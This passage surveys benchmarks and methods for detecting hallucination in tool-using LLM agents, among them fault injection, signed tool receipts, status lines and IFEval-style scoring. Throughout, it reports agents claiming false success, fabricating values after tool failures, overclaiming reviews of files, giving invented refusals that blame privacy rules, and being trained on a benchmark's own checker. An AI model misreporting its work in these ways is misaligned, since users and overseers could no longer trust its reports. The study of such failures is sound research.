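The responsible step is harder to find in longer runs. GPT-5 found it in 40.3% of runs with up to five steps and 23.9% of runs with eleven or more. When Liu and colleagues showed GPT-5 the run one step at a time and stopped at the first error it reported, its accuracy in finding the step rose from 32.7% to 42.7%, but it used more than three times as many tokens and its verdicts became slightly worse.

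AgentHallu's runs are also harder than an ordinary sample. Liu and colleagues dropped every run on which four language models all agreed about whether it contained a hallucination and at which step, which removed most of the easy cases. Those four models, which include GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are among the 13 tested, so the filter probably lowered their scores the most.

Detection was still difficult on a benchmark without this filter. *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) introduces Trajel, a set of 225 runs by teams of agents that handle industrial equipment. Human reviewers assessed each run before looking at an LLM judge's verdict, and found hallucinations in 153 of the 224 runs with complete labels. The judge reached an F1 of 0.855, but marking every run as hallucinated would score 0.812.

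The judge's precision and recall imply that it caught 141 of the 153 hallucinated runs and wrongly flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. It also caught some errors for the wrong reason, identifying only 3 of 17 references to things that never happened in the run and 4 of 21 faulty inferences. It did better on factual errors, identifying 50 of 65. These matter most for scoring outputs because the reviewers found them more often in the final response than anywhere else.

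### Judging a single decision in MIRAGE-Bench

A detector that reads a whole run has to search a long record for an error that may not exist. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) narrow the task in *MIRAGE-Bench*. They ran agents on websites, software repositories and simulated offices, and saved the complete record just before points where a hallucination was likely. Each model under test receives one snapshot and produces the next action. An LLM judge then assesses only that action.

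In one snapshot, the agent has asked a colleague for a list of meeting participants, and the colleague asks which department organised the meeting. The record doesn't contain the answer. The model DeepSeek-chat answered "Engineering", while Gemini 2.5 Flash asked its user. The errors are natural in that the model makes them itself, but the researchers chose the situations and used a language model to write more variants.

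The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, scores a faithful action 2, a hallucinated one 0 and anything in between 1. Its prompt describes the type of trap to check for in the snapshot. It agreed with human annotators on 75.6% of 160 samples, and on 78.9% of the hallucinated ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as accurate overall (76.9%) but better on the hallucinated samples (89.5%).

Even when given only one action to grade and a description of the trap, the judges disagreed with people on nearly a quarter of cases. Some of those disagreements may be between neighbouring grades, which is less serious than confusing a faithful action with a hallucinated one.

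The benchmark's main results measure how often agents hallucinate, not how well detectors catch it. For example, the judge marked 33.9% of GPT-4o's actions and 29.0% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's as hallucinated. Since every snapshot contains a trap, these rates don't show how often the models hallucinate in ordinary use.

### Checking claims against signed records

An LLM judge that reads a whole run can rely on the wrong evidence when deciding whether the agent succeeded. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents that reported success when the database showed they had failed. On a customer-service benchmark, LLM judges treated the agents' confident wording as evidence of completion. On a benchmark of everyday apps, longer and more complex sequences of actions swayed the judges.

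Faithfulness scorers check each claim against the observations, which leaves less that can sway the judge. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) recommends keeping a log of executed calls for this check, after finding that judges given only a reference text ranked models differently.

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, turns the log into a set of signed receipts. Suppose a user asks an agent to check for emails from Alice:

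1. The application runs the search, which finds three emails. It writes a receipt with the tool's name, the number of results, and key facts such as the sender and subject.
2. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the language model never sees, so the model can't forge one.
3. The model receives the search results and the receipt's ID. It writes its answer and labels each claim as a tool result, an inference, or another type of statement, with the ID of the supporting receipt.
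4. A program compares each claim with its receipt. If the model reports five emails, the number doesn't match. If it cites a search that never ran, there is no receipt.

Detection depends mostly on comparing the output with the receipt. The signature protects the receipt against forgery, but an ordinary log that the model couldn't edit would allow the same checks.

To test the system, Basu built NyayaVerifyBench, which has 1,200 answers with inserted errors and 600 sound ones, in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Each of six error types appears 200 times. The table compares receipts with a small trained classifier and with asking the model twice to see whether its answers agree:

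| Inserted error | Receipts (%) | Classifier (%) | Asking twice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites a call that never ran | 94.2 | 65 | 38 |
| Reports no results when there were some | 91.3 | 60 | 35 |
| Changes a fact | 89.1 | 68 | 41 |
| Changes the number of results | 87.6 | 71 | 52 |
| Presents an inference as a tool result | 82.3 | 72 | 55 |
| Cites a web page it never opened | 78.4 | 58 | 48 |
| **False alarms on sound answers** | 4 | 10 | 12 |

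The receipts add 12 milliseconds per answer and no fee. Fetching cited web pages again to check them takes 200 to 500 milliseconds, and asking twice adds three to five seconds and about $0.03. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the average across the six types of hallucination is 87.2%, and the two figures should match because the types are equally common.

The benchmark suits the method unusually well because a receipt stores the number of results, and one of the inserted errors changes that number. Natural errors may instead be misleading paraphrases or bad inferences from correct facts. Basu acknowledges that receipts can miss misleading paraphrases and don't test inferences. The comparison also leaves out the most obvious alternative, an LLM judge that reads the answer alongside the tool results.

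Even a 4% false-alarm rate can be a problem when hallucinations are rare. If 50 of 1,000 answers contained one, a detector with these rates would catch about 44 of them and wrongly flag 38 of the 950 sound answers, so nearly half of its warnings would be false. On NyayaVerifyBench, where two-thirds of the answers contain an error, about 98% of the same detector's warnings would be right.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) checked for natural errors using a record of which files agents had seen. They asked agents built on 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review sets of files. A program used the tool results to list the files each agent had seen any part of. An LLM judge then compared this list with the agent's final report, without reading the rest of the run.

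In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file entirely. In 80.4% of those runs, the report either claimed a full review or didn't mention the missed files. The program determines what the agent read, so the judge only has to interpret what the agent claimed. These percentages measure how often agents misreport their work, but they don't show what share of the misreports the check catches.

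A verifier can also misjudge an answer when the record is incomplete. In one test from *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), a tool reported that it had found 20 documents from 1920, and the agent told the user that the archive contained exactly 20. The tool's message omitted information needed to interpret the number. Across the tests, most verifiers reversed their verdicts when they saw a version of the message that included the missing information.

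### Comparing results on inserted and natural errors

Inserted errors are useful because the researcher knows where each one is and can create as many as needed. But a model usually writes them, and the edit may leave signs that natural errors don't have. Even so, inserted errors aren't always easy to detect. TRACE and HaluCheck both used them, and judges labelled about 95% of steps correctly in the TRACE experiment, while the best accuracy on HaluCheck was 72%.

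Qiu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether results carry over between benchmarks, because they also ran their 14 models on AgentHallu. The models that flagged the most hallucinated runs on one benchmark tended to do so on the other (correlation 0.87). For accuracy, the correlation was only 0.17, which is not statistically significant. How often a model flags hallucinations seems to carry over, but there is little sign that its ability to tell sound runs from faulty ones does.

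That evidence is limited. With 14 models, the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy correlation runs from about −0.4 to 0.64. Most of the models also had similar accuracy on HaluCheck's English runs, which makes a correlation hard to detect. A second reason for caution is that when Qiu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on inserted errors, the models improved on HaluCheck but got worse on AgentHallu.

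The main results can be put on one scale by converting them to accuracy and adding the score of a detector that marks everything as hallucinated:

| Benchmark | Errors | Detector's task | Best accuracy (%) | Marking everything (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluCheck, English | Inserted | Judge the whole run | 72.4 | 50.0 |
| AgentHallu | Natural, easy cases removed | Judge the whole run | 70.6 | 63.9 |
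| Trajel | Natural | Judge the whole run | 78.6 | 68.3 |
| NyayaVerifyBench | Inserted | Check claims against receipts | 90.1 | 66.7 |

HaluCheck and AgentHallu define hallucination differently, and their best scores come from different models, so their similar scores don't show that inserted and natural errors are equally hard to find. The table also doesn't show that receipts are better than LLM judges, because nobody tested both on the same answers. A fair comparison would test both detectors on the same natural runs, with the same tool records, and report false alarms separately for each.

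## What does the agent report when the call is wrong or the tool returns nothing usable?

Researchers can test how an agent reports a bad result by causing one. They can change the agent's call before it runs, so that the tool returns the answer to a different question, or leave the call alone and replace the observation with something unusable.

### Four checks on each run

Bhaskar Gurram took the first approach in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*. The 13 models in the study date from 2023 to 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The tools simulate a weather service, a shared calendar, a medical records system and a shop. Because the simulations are predictable, a program can work out what any call should have returned, except a call to the calendar.

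The benchmark came with reference answers, but they describe the task instead of answering it. A typical one is "Weather analysis for Mumbai". In the sample used for the main tests, no reference contained a value that wasn't already in the request. Gurram therefore wrote a validator, a program that ignores the references and makes four checks:

- **Tools:** the agent ran every required call, in the required order.
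- **Parameters:** the arguments that reached the tool match the request.
- **State:** if the task changes a record, the agent made the right changes and no others.
- **Answer values:** the answer contains every required value, and each temperature, price, date or name in it comes from the gold observation, the request or a simple calculation.

A run is correct only if it passes every check that applies. Suppose the agent calls get_temperature for Manchester and says, "It is 11 °C in Manchester." The run fails on both parameters and answer values, the latter because the gold observation is London's 14 °C. Gurram calls the answer-values check faithfulness, although it doesn't compare the answer with what the agent received.

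The validator works out the correct calls from the request because the calls stored in the benchmark's task files were unreliable. In 360 of 945 tasks (38%), the stored calls contradicted the request, for example by naming a different product. Scoring against them would have cut measured accuracy from 46.8% to 27.5%. Gurram also varied 20 smaller scoring rules one at a time, and none changed accuracy by more than 2.7 points.

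### Changing one argument

The main experiment changes a single argument in the agent's first call:

1. The agent requests the weather in London.
2. Before the tool runs, the software replaces "London" with "Manchester". This is a valid city, so no error appears.
3. The agent receives Manchester's weather and carries on. It can repeat the call if it notices the problem.
4. The validator scores the run, along with a second run of the same task by the same model with no change.

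Other tasks got a different patient, a related drug or a date shifted by 180 days. Across 1,085 pairs of runs from seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Only pairs with different results affect this increase. In 286 pairs the run was wrong only with the change, and in 47 it was wrong only without it:

increase = (286 − 47) / 1,085 = 22.0 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval runs from 18.4 to 25.5 points. The 47 reversals show that two runs of the same task can differ by chance.

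In many pairs the altered call never reached a tool, or the agent made other calls that failed. Gurram also looked at the 376 pairs in which the altered run made at least one call and none failed validation. In those pairs the error rate rose 44.7 points, from 26.3% to 71.0%. Because they were selected by what happened after the change, they are weaker evidence about cause, but they come closer to showing what a wrong argument does once a tool accepts it.

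Agents rarely recovered. In 157 of the 286 pairs that became wrong, the agent never made the call with the right argument, and in 135 of those its answer also failed the check on values. In another 39 pairs, the agent refused to answer. The validator counts these refusals as errors, although one may be much better for the user than a false temperature.

Errors rose by only 0.6 points for Gemini-2.0-Flash and 2.9 for GPT-4o-mini. Gemini's small increase is weak evidence of robustness, because it ran no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs and so usually had no call to corrupt. A model can do well on this kind of robustness test by not using its tools.

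### Why the other scorers missed the effect

Gurram scored the same pairs with LLM judges and with a substring check, all of which compared the answer with the benchmark's reference:

| Scorer | Wrong only with the change | Wrong only without it | Increase in errors (points) | Increase where calls ran cleanly (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator | 286 | 47 | +22.0 | +44.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini judge | 156 | 106 | +4.6 | +13.6 |
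| Three LLM judges, majority vote | 118 | 91 | +2.5 | +9.6 |
| Substring check | 76 | 111 | −3.2 | −9.6 |

The LLM judges could not tell which temperature was right, because a reference such as "Weather analysis for London" is consistent with both 14 °C and 11 °C. The three judges also marked 67.2% of the unaltered runs wrong, so there were few accepted answers that the change could make them reject.

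The substring check accepts an answer if it contains one of a few words from the reference, such as "London" or "weather", so "It is 11 °C in London" passes. This explains why the check missed the new errors, but not why the error rate it measured fell. Agents that received a puzzling result may have repeated more of the request in their answers, though the study doesn't test this.

These LLM judges had nothing useful to compare the answer with, so the results don't show that LLM judges are generally poor at scoring answers. A judge that saw the gold observation could do much better.

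The choice of scorer also changed the ranking of the models. On the same 306 unaltered runs, Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 63.4% on the substring check but 5.6% with the validator, because it usually mentioned the right city or event without looking anything up. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 54.3% on the substring check and 77.1% with the validator. Kendall's tau between the two scorers' rankings of seven models was 0.14, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

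Comparing the scorers with people would not have shown which was right, because the annotators used the same uninformative references as the judge. Three annotators labelled 100 altered runs and agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.88, using a version for three raters). The two scorers looked equally good against the annotators' majority verdict, with a kappa of 0.54 for the GPT-4o-mini judge and 0.53 for the validator.

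One person compared the 18 disagreements between the validator and the annotators with the gold observations, and found the validator right in 16, the annotators right in none, and two ambiguous. In eight cases the agent had run no tool and had described a plausible result instead. In four it had correctly declined an impossible request, such as booking an occupied slot, and the annotators had marked it wrong. The count of 16 could be slightly off because only one person checked, but high agreement among the annotators clearly didn't make their labels correct.

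The validator can also run on the answer alone, which is useful when nobody kept the record of the calls. On 1,040 runs, the answer check accepted 49.4% and the full set of checks accepted 41.5%. A run must pass the answer check to pass the full set, so the 7.9-point difference comes from runs that gave the right values but failed another check. There were about 82 of these, or one in six of the runs that passed the answer check.

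### Answers about calls that never ran

Some agents reported a result when no tool had returned anything. In the altered runs, the rate of these fabrications was 0% for GPT-4o, 10.5% for DeepSeek-V3, 18.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 38.5% for Gemini-2.0-Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These rates are probably underestimates, because they come from a fixed set of rules that caught only about two-thirds of the cases an LLM judge flagged.

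Most of these fabrications come from a flaw in the scaffold, which parses the model's text for either an action or a final answer. Sometimes a model writes both at once, such as a request for London's weather followed immediately by a final answer giving a temperature. The scaffold should have run the tool and sent the result back to the model, but it prioritized the final answer and ended the run, so the user received the model's guess.

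This happened in 462 of the 469 altered runs in which a proprietary model called no tool. Stopping generation after each action would prevent it. Using a model's native calling format also helps. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 93.5% of runs with its native format, compared with 61% with this scaffold. The fabrication rates therefore depend on both the model and its scaffold.

Simulating the tools seems to contribute less to the fabrication. In a pilot with four OpenAI models and a different set of tasks, the fabrication rate was 13.8% with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

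Gurram also tried a simple safeguard that withholds an answer after repeated tool errors or if the answer contains a number found in no observation. For GPT-4o-mini, it cut the share of wrong answers from 55.8% to 32.8%, as scored by the substring check. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have cut it to 37.1%. The safeguard did worse than random when scored by the validator. It withheld answers on 100 tasks the model got wrong without it, while random withholding would have done so on 130. This was partly because the number rule flagged list numbering and pieces of dates. The rule also misses the Manchester error, as would any check that searches only for numbers.

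### When the tool returns nothing usable

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) leaves the tool call unchanged and replaces its result. The benchmark has 1,024 requests for values held in fictional company systems, such as a bank balance or a stock level. The model has to call the tool, and the call is well formed, but the result is always unusable and retrying returns the same result.

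Suppose a user asks for an account balance and the tool returns "#Zx!!" in the balance field. An LLM judge gives the model's answer one of four labels:

| Label | What the answer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report | Gives no value and blames the failed lookup | "The balance came back unreadable, so I can't tell you what it is." |
| Unfaithful refusal | Gives no value and invents another reason | "I'm not permitted to view balances." |
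| Hedged | Gives a value with a warning | "It shows #Zx!!, which may be an error." |
| Fabrication | Gives a value without a warning | "Your balance is $4,182.30." |

Two rates follow from the labels:

fabrication rate = fabrications / all runs
dishonest rate = (fabrications + unfaithful refusals) / all runs

To recognise an unfaithful refusal, the judge needs information about what the tool can do. "I can't look up balances" is false if the tool can look up balances, but true if it only returns addresses. In 336 of the requests, the user asks for something outside the tool's stated purpose, and the judge often mislabelled truthful refusals of these requests. Sethi and colleagues therefore base their main results on the other 688 requests.

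Gemini 2.5 Flash, the main model, had a dishonest rate of 14.10% (97 of 688 runs) when the prompt told it to base its answers on the tool's value. All but one of the 97 were fabrications. With a neutral prompt, the rate was 10.17%.

Unfaithful refusals are rare when a tool returns nothing usable, but the wording of the prompt can make them more common. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) gave four older models empty or damaged results and found one unfaithful refusal in 396 runs. After adding a reminder about privacy and data security to the prompt, Singh found 15 in 380 runs. Most involved medical records. A developer who saw one of these refusals could mistake a broken database for a working privacy rule.

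Sethi and colleagues' results differed greatly depending on whether the failure was signalled. A signalled failure has the status "error", while an unsignalled one has the status "ok" even though the requested value is missing, damaged or out of date.

| Failure | Status | Dishonest, tool-based prompt (%) | Dishonest, neutral prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | ok | 45.3 | 30.2 |
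| Value corrupted | ok | 23.3 | 16.3 |
| Value out of date or unavailable | ok | 18.6 | 7.0 |
| Needed field missing | ok | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Empty result | ok | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Result cut off before the value | ok | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| Server error | error | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Timeout | error | 0.0 | 1.2 |

Each figure comes from 86 runs. With the tool-based prompt, none of the 172 signalled failures led to a dishonest answer, though the true rate could still be about 2%.

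The highest fabrication rates need careful interpretation because the label covers two different faults. A model that invents a balance of $4,182.30 is fabricating in the ordinary sense. A model that says "Your balance is #Zx!!" gets the same label, although it is repeating exactly what the tool returned and the user can see that something is wrong. The two failures with the highest rates both leave some text where the value should be, so many of these cases may be the model repeating that text.

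### Giving the model a way to report failure

Sethi and colleagues then added an instruction telling the model to begin its answer with a status line saying whether retrieval was OK or FAILED. The instruction listed examples of failure, including empty, redacted and unreadable results. The dishonest rate fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Of the 688 runs, 92 improved and one got worse.

Telling the model to check the result, without offering it a failure status, worked less well. The rate was 6.54% when such an instruction was added and 4.51% when one replaced the instruction to rely on the tool's value. The status line also helped with prompts from three popular agent frameworks. On the domains reserved for the final test, it cut CrewAI's rate, the highest of the three, from 28.29% to 6.09%. None of the nine frameworks that Sethi and colleagues examined tells the model what to do when a tool fails.

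Developers can also easily monitor the line. When the model wrote FAILED, the judge rated the answer honest more than 99% of the time. When the model left out the line despite the instruction, nearly half of its answers were fabrications.

Every tool result in the benchmark is unusable, so a model that always wrote FAILED would get a perfect score, and the test can't show whether the instruction makes a model reject good results. The status line was tested on only one model. Three others were tested with the neutral and tool-based prompts, and the tool-based prompt raised the fabrication rate by 17.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 6.2 for gpt-oss-120b and 15.3 for gpt-oss-20b. An instruction to check the result lowered the rate for all three, though one of the drops could be due to chance.

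The labels also have limits, because the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, comes from the same family as the main model, and one person checked a sample of only 30 answers. The judge and that person agreed on 17 of 18 requests within the tool's purpose.

### Visible errors do not always produce honest reports

In the Sethi benchmark, the user only asks for a value. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, a failure such as a browser timeout or a crashed test program, and usually pressured them to answer anyway. People labeled all 3,600 responses.

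With an ordinary prompt, 22.8% of the responses claimed a success that hadn't happened. Among the first three models tested, the rate was 85.0% when the user demanded a choice between fixed options. It was also high when the user asked the model to hide the failure, but close to zero for neutral requests, urgent requests and requests that suggested an expected answer. Each condition used different tasks, so the wording may not be the only cause of these differences. But the near-zero rate for neutral requests fits Sethi and colleagues' result, and the high rates show that an error message alone isn't enough to stop a model from claiming false success when the user demands a fixed choice or asks it to hide the failure.

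A fixed format also helped here. False claims of success fell to 0.8% when the model had to fill in fields for status, evidence, limitations and next action, compared with 9.3% when it was only instructed to be transparent. Like the status-line test, this benchmark is limited by having no successful tool calls.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, let agents work around the fault. Their 30 tasks use real files and databases, take at least two to seven calls, and always offer another route to the answer. In 2,100 runs with a fault, four agents gave these results:

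| Fault | Correct (%) | Fabricated (%) | Honest failure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only part of the data returned | 39.5 | 38.3 | 22.2 |
| Data malformed | 55.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| Timeout | 60.0 | 14.7 | 25.3 |
| Permission denied | 6.6 | 15.3 | 78.1 |

Even when agents were flatly denied permission, they fabricated a value in 15.3% of runs. But this study defines fabrication more broadly than the others do, as any wrong value stated as fact. That includes an arithmetic mistake by an agent that found another source.

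Agents fabricated more often after partial data than after any visible error. To check that the returned content was responsible, Kaynar and colleagues changed only that content and kept the tool and the point of failure the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after partial data and 16.0% after an explicit denial.

### Wrong results that look right

In one of these runs, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call this a fabrication, but a faithfulness check would pass it because every number the agent used came from the tool's output.

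The study's own safeguard used a program to look for the answer's values in the tool results and redo simple sums, and it asked the agent to revise if they didn't match. When an LLM also supervised the run, fabrication across all faults fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. On partial data, it fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and the program alone didn't reduce it at all. Telling agents not to make up data didn't help there either, because they hadn't noticed that anything was missing.

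*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) compared the effects of altering tool descriptions, user requests, tool results and the running environment for seven models. Altering tool results did the most damage.

Real services can produce misleading results without any tampering. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent requests to commercial data services whose documentation didn't list all the accepted terms. In one people-search service, a search for the seniority level "vp" found 28,417 people, while "vice_president" found none and raised no error. The agent's argument was wrong, but the empty result looked like a valid answer.

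They then ran 12 models on ordinary requests. In 94 runs the service returned zero rows, usually because the agent had picked a reasonable term that the service didn't recognise. The agent told the user that no such people or records existed in 41% of these runs, and invented a figure in 12%. Agents tried another term in 11 runs and never found one that worked. (The researchers are affiliated with the company whose platform they used to reach the services.)

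Whether "no results" counts as a fabrication depends on the definition. Singh reports a fabrication rate of 56.6%, but that figure includes answers such as "no transactions found" after a tool returned an empty list. A customer with no transactions would produce the same empty list, so the agent can't tell from the list alone whether something failed. The answer may be false, but it is a normal interpretation of what the tool returned. Rates that include such answers shouldn't be compared with rates that cover only invented values.

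An extra query can sometimes tell the two apart. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, studied services that ignore part of a request. Suppose a catalogue contains 100 red items, of which 30 are large. The agent asks for the number of large red items, but the service ignores the size and returns 100. Nothing in that reply looks wrong. The software around the agent can check it by also asking for red items that are not large, and for all red items:

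large red items + red items that are not large = all red items

A working service gives 30 + 70 = 100. The faulty one gives 100 + 100 = 200 instead of 100, so its count can't be trusted.

Detecting the fault did little good unless the agent had an alternative to giving a number. These are the results for seven open models:

| What the software does | Wrong answers with a fault (%) | Correct answers without a fault (%) |
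|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0 | 84.9 |
| Warns the agent | 70.1 | 86.3 |
| Warns it and allows "cannot be determined" | 18.2 | 83.5 |
| Withholds the number | 1.7 | 84.9 |

Newer models had the same weakness. Three versions of GPT-5.6 gave wrong answers in 70.2% of runs with no check and in 0.5% of runs when the software withheld the number.

The last column shows results with working tools, which the status-line experiment didn't test. Allowing the agent to say it didn't know barely reduced its correct answers with those tools. But when a prompt urged caution and allowed the same reply, without giving evidence of a fault, 73.3% of answers were still wrong. A status line can therefore help when the problem is visible in the result, as with "#Zx!!", but probably not when the result is a plausible number.

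### When a good result contradicts the model's memory

A tool can also return a usable value that the model doesn't use. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests this with 750 questions from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. The tools return values chosen to differ from what a model probably remembers, and the returned value is the correct answer. For example, a tool might return a share price of $247.83 when the training data suggest about $180.

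An answer is labelled clean if the model called the right tool and used its value. The other labels cover skipping the tool, ignoring its result, and adding invented details to it. Five of the 19 models scored as follows:

| Model | Clean (%) | Skipped the tool (%) | Ignored the result (%) | Invented details (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.33 | 11.80 | 1.74 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.33 | 19.87 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
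| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79.14 | 14.17 | 5.48 | 1.20 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.58 | 24.23 | 11.17 | 2.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.32 | 20.64 | 30.43 | 1.61 |

Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4-Mini have almost the same overall score but need different fixes. On runs where the model didn't skip the tool, Qwen misused the result 1.0% of the time (0.80/80.13) and GPT-5.4-Mini 7.8% (6.68/85.83). Almost all of Qwen's failures come from skipping the tool.

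These models had unusually clear instructions. In the finance prompt, for example, the rule labeled most important is that the tool's value is the truth even if it contradicts what the model remembers. Models with an ordinary prompt might ignore results more often. The labels are also less certain for outputs than for calls. Soni combined the verdicts of a rule-based program and two LLM judges, whose kappa was 0.78 for skipped tools and 0.53 for ignored results. At least one judge also counted a call to the wrong tool as a skip, which may be why Llama-3.1-8B has a skip rate of 21% even though it called a tool on 98% of a separate set of questions that didn't need one.

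ToolFailBench rewards an agent for accepting a surprising value, while Dip and colleagues' benchmark penalises one for accepting a false value. An agent that trusted every result would do well on the first and badly on the second. To do well on both, an agent needs evidence that a result is faulty, because neither surprise nor plausibility reliably shows whether the result is correct.

### What accuracy leaves out

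Ordinary accuracy gives zero to an agent that says the database is unavailable, and also to one that makes up a balance. Kaynar and colleagues separated the two, and their four models look different as a result:

| Model | Correct (%) | Fabricated (%) | Honest failure (%) | Fabricated share of all failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6 | 5.5 | 26.9 | 17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9 | 19.0 | 18.1 | 51 |
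| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0 | 18.7 | 48.4 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9 | 25.9 | 55.2 | 32 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was less than five points behind DeepSeek-V4 on accuracy, but it fabricated more than three times as often. It fabricated about as often as Llama-3.1-70B, which gave roughly half as many correct answers. As the last column shows, about half of Haiku's failures look like successes to the user.

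Adding the extra label reduces reliability only slightly. Two LLM judges agreed on 94% of runs (kappa 0.91) when they sorted answers into correct, fabricated and honest failure. They agreed on 67% (kappa 0.58) when they had to name the exact type of faulty behaviour, such as drifting from the goal.

Accuracy alone can also mislead developers about whether a change improves the agent. Kaynar and colleagues' safeguard lowered Claude Haiku's accuracy by 5.7 points and its fabrication rate by 6.9 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have dropped it. In another test, they stopped the four agents from writing out their reasoning before each action. Accuracy barely changed (45.6% to 45.5%), but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%.

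## How is adherence to instructions measured?

Besides asking for a correct answer, instructions may set a word limit, specify a file format, ask for a polite tone, or forbid the agent to mention prices. Each requirement is a constraint. To score adherence, an evaluator lists the constraints that apply, checks whether the output meets each one, and combines the results.

Adherence is separate from truth. In the London example, "It is 11 °C in London" followed both instructions but was false, while "It is 57.2 °F in London" was true but used the wrong unit. An evaluator who scored only adherence would rank the false answer higher.

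### Constraints a program can check

The best-known test of adherence is IFEval, which uses only constraints that a short program can verify. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it with 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint. Some constraints set the number of words, sentences or paragraphs. Others require a keyword, a language, a JSON format or an exact closing phrase, or ban commas.

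The program checks nothing else. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and sets a limit of 487 words. An answer that named the wrong person would pass if it was short enough.

Strict scoring applies the check to the response exactly as the model wrote it. This can fail a response for trivial reasons, for example when the model puts the required closing phrase in bold and so surrounds it with asterisks. Loose scoring therefore makes three possible edits: removing the asterisks, removing the first line (often "Sure, here it is") and removing the last line. Using or skipping each edit gives 2³ = 8 versions of the response, including the original. A constraint passes if any version meets it:

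loose(response, constraint) = 1 if at least one of the eight versions meets the constraint, otherwise 0

Loose scoring also misses some real violations. A 105-word answer meets a 100-word limit if its last line contains at least five of those words. Different constraints can also pass on different versions of the same answer. If the required closing phrase pushes an answer over the limit, the length check passes on the version without the last line, and the phrase check passes on the original. Zhou and colleagues recommend loose scores only as a complement to strict ones.

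Both kinds of scoring give two accuracies. Accuracy per instruction is the share of all constraints that the model met, and accuracy per prompt is the share of prompts on which it met every constraint. Here is an invented set of three prompts:

| Request | Constraints | Met (strict) | Met (loose) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather report | At most 50 words; no commas; all lower case | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
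| Apology email | Three bullet points; "refund" at least twice; end with "Thank you for waiting." | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Order summary | A title in double angle brackets; no use of "delay" | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

The email ends with the right phrase, but in bold. The order summary uses the word "delay" in the middle, where none of the edits removes it. The four scores are:

- strict, per instruction: (3 + 2 + 1)/8 = 75%
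- strict, per prompt: 1/3 = 33%
- loose, per instruction: (3 + 3 + 1)/8 = 87.5%
- loose, per prompt: 2/3 = 67%

One set of outputs can therefore score from 33% to 87.5% depending on the metric, so a published IFEval score means little without the metric's name. In the original test, GPT-4 scored 76.9% per prompt and 83.6% per instruction with strict scoring, and 79.3% and 85.4% with loose scoring.

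Some developers add their own conditions. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred models, scores a response zero if it is incoherent or in the wrong language, however many explicit constraints it meets.

### From IFEval to IFBench

IFEval no longer separates the best models well. The tracking site LLM Stats lists a top score of 95.0%, for Qwen3.5-27B, and an average of 84.4% across 64 models. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) notes that even some two-billion-parameter models score above 80%.

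They attribute this to overfitting. IFEval has only 25 constraint templates, and developers can train on them directly. For example, *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025) describes training a model with IFEval's strict checker. On instruction-following examples, the model earned a reward of 1 if it met every constraint and 0 otherwise. Such training may teach a model to follow instructions in general, or mostly to follow those 25 kinds of constraint.

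Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench, which has 58 new constraints and 300 test prompts. They added the constraints to previously unpublished requests from real users. One constraint requires twice as many statements as questions. Others involve copying part of the prompt, counting, or manipulating words. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%.

Pyatkin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on IFEval's constraints and 29 others, none of them from IFBench. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. Some of the skill carried over to constraints it hadn't been trained on, but its IFBench score was still less than half its IFEval score.

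The same training lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, from 33.5 to 21.3. Suppose a user asks for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice. A model can write a usable recipe that repeats "the", or a bad recipe that obeys the rule. The checker rewards only the bad recipe, and Pyatkin and colleagues found that models trained this way tend to obey the rule even when doing so makes the answer worse.

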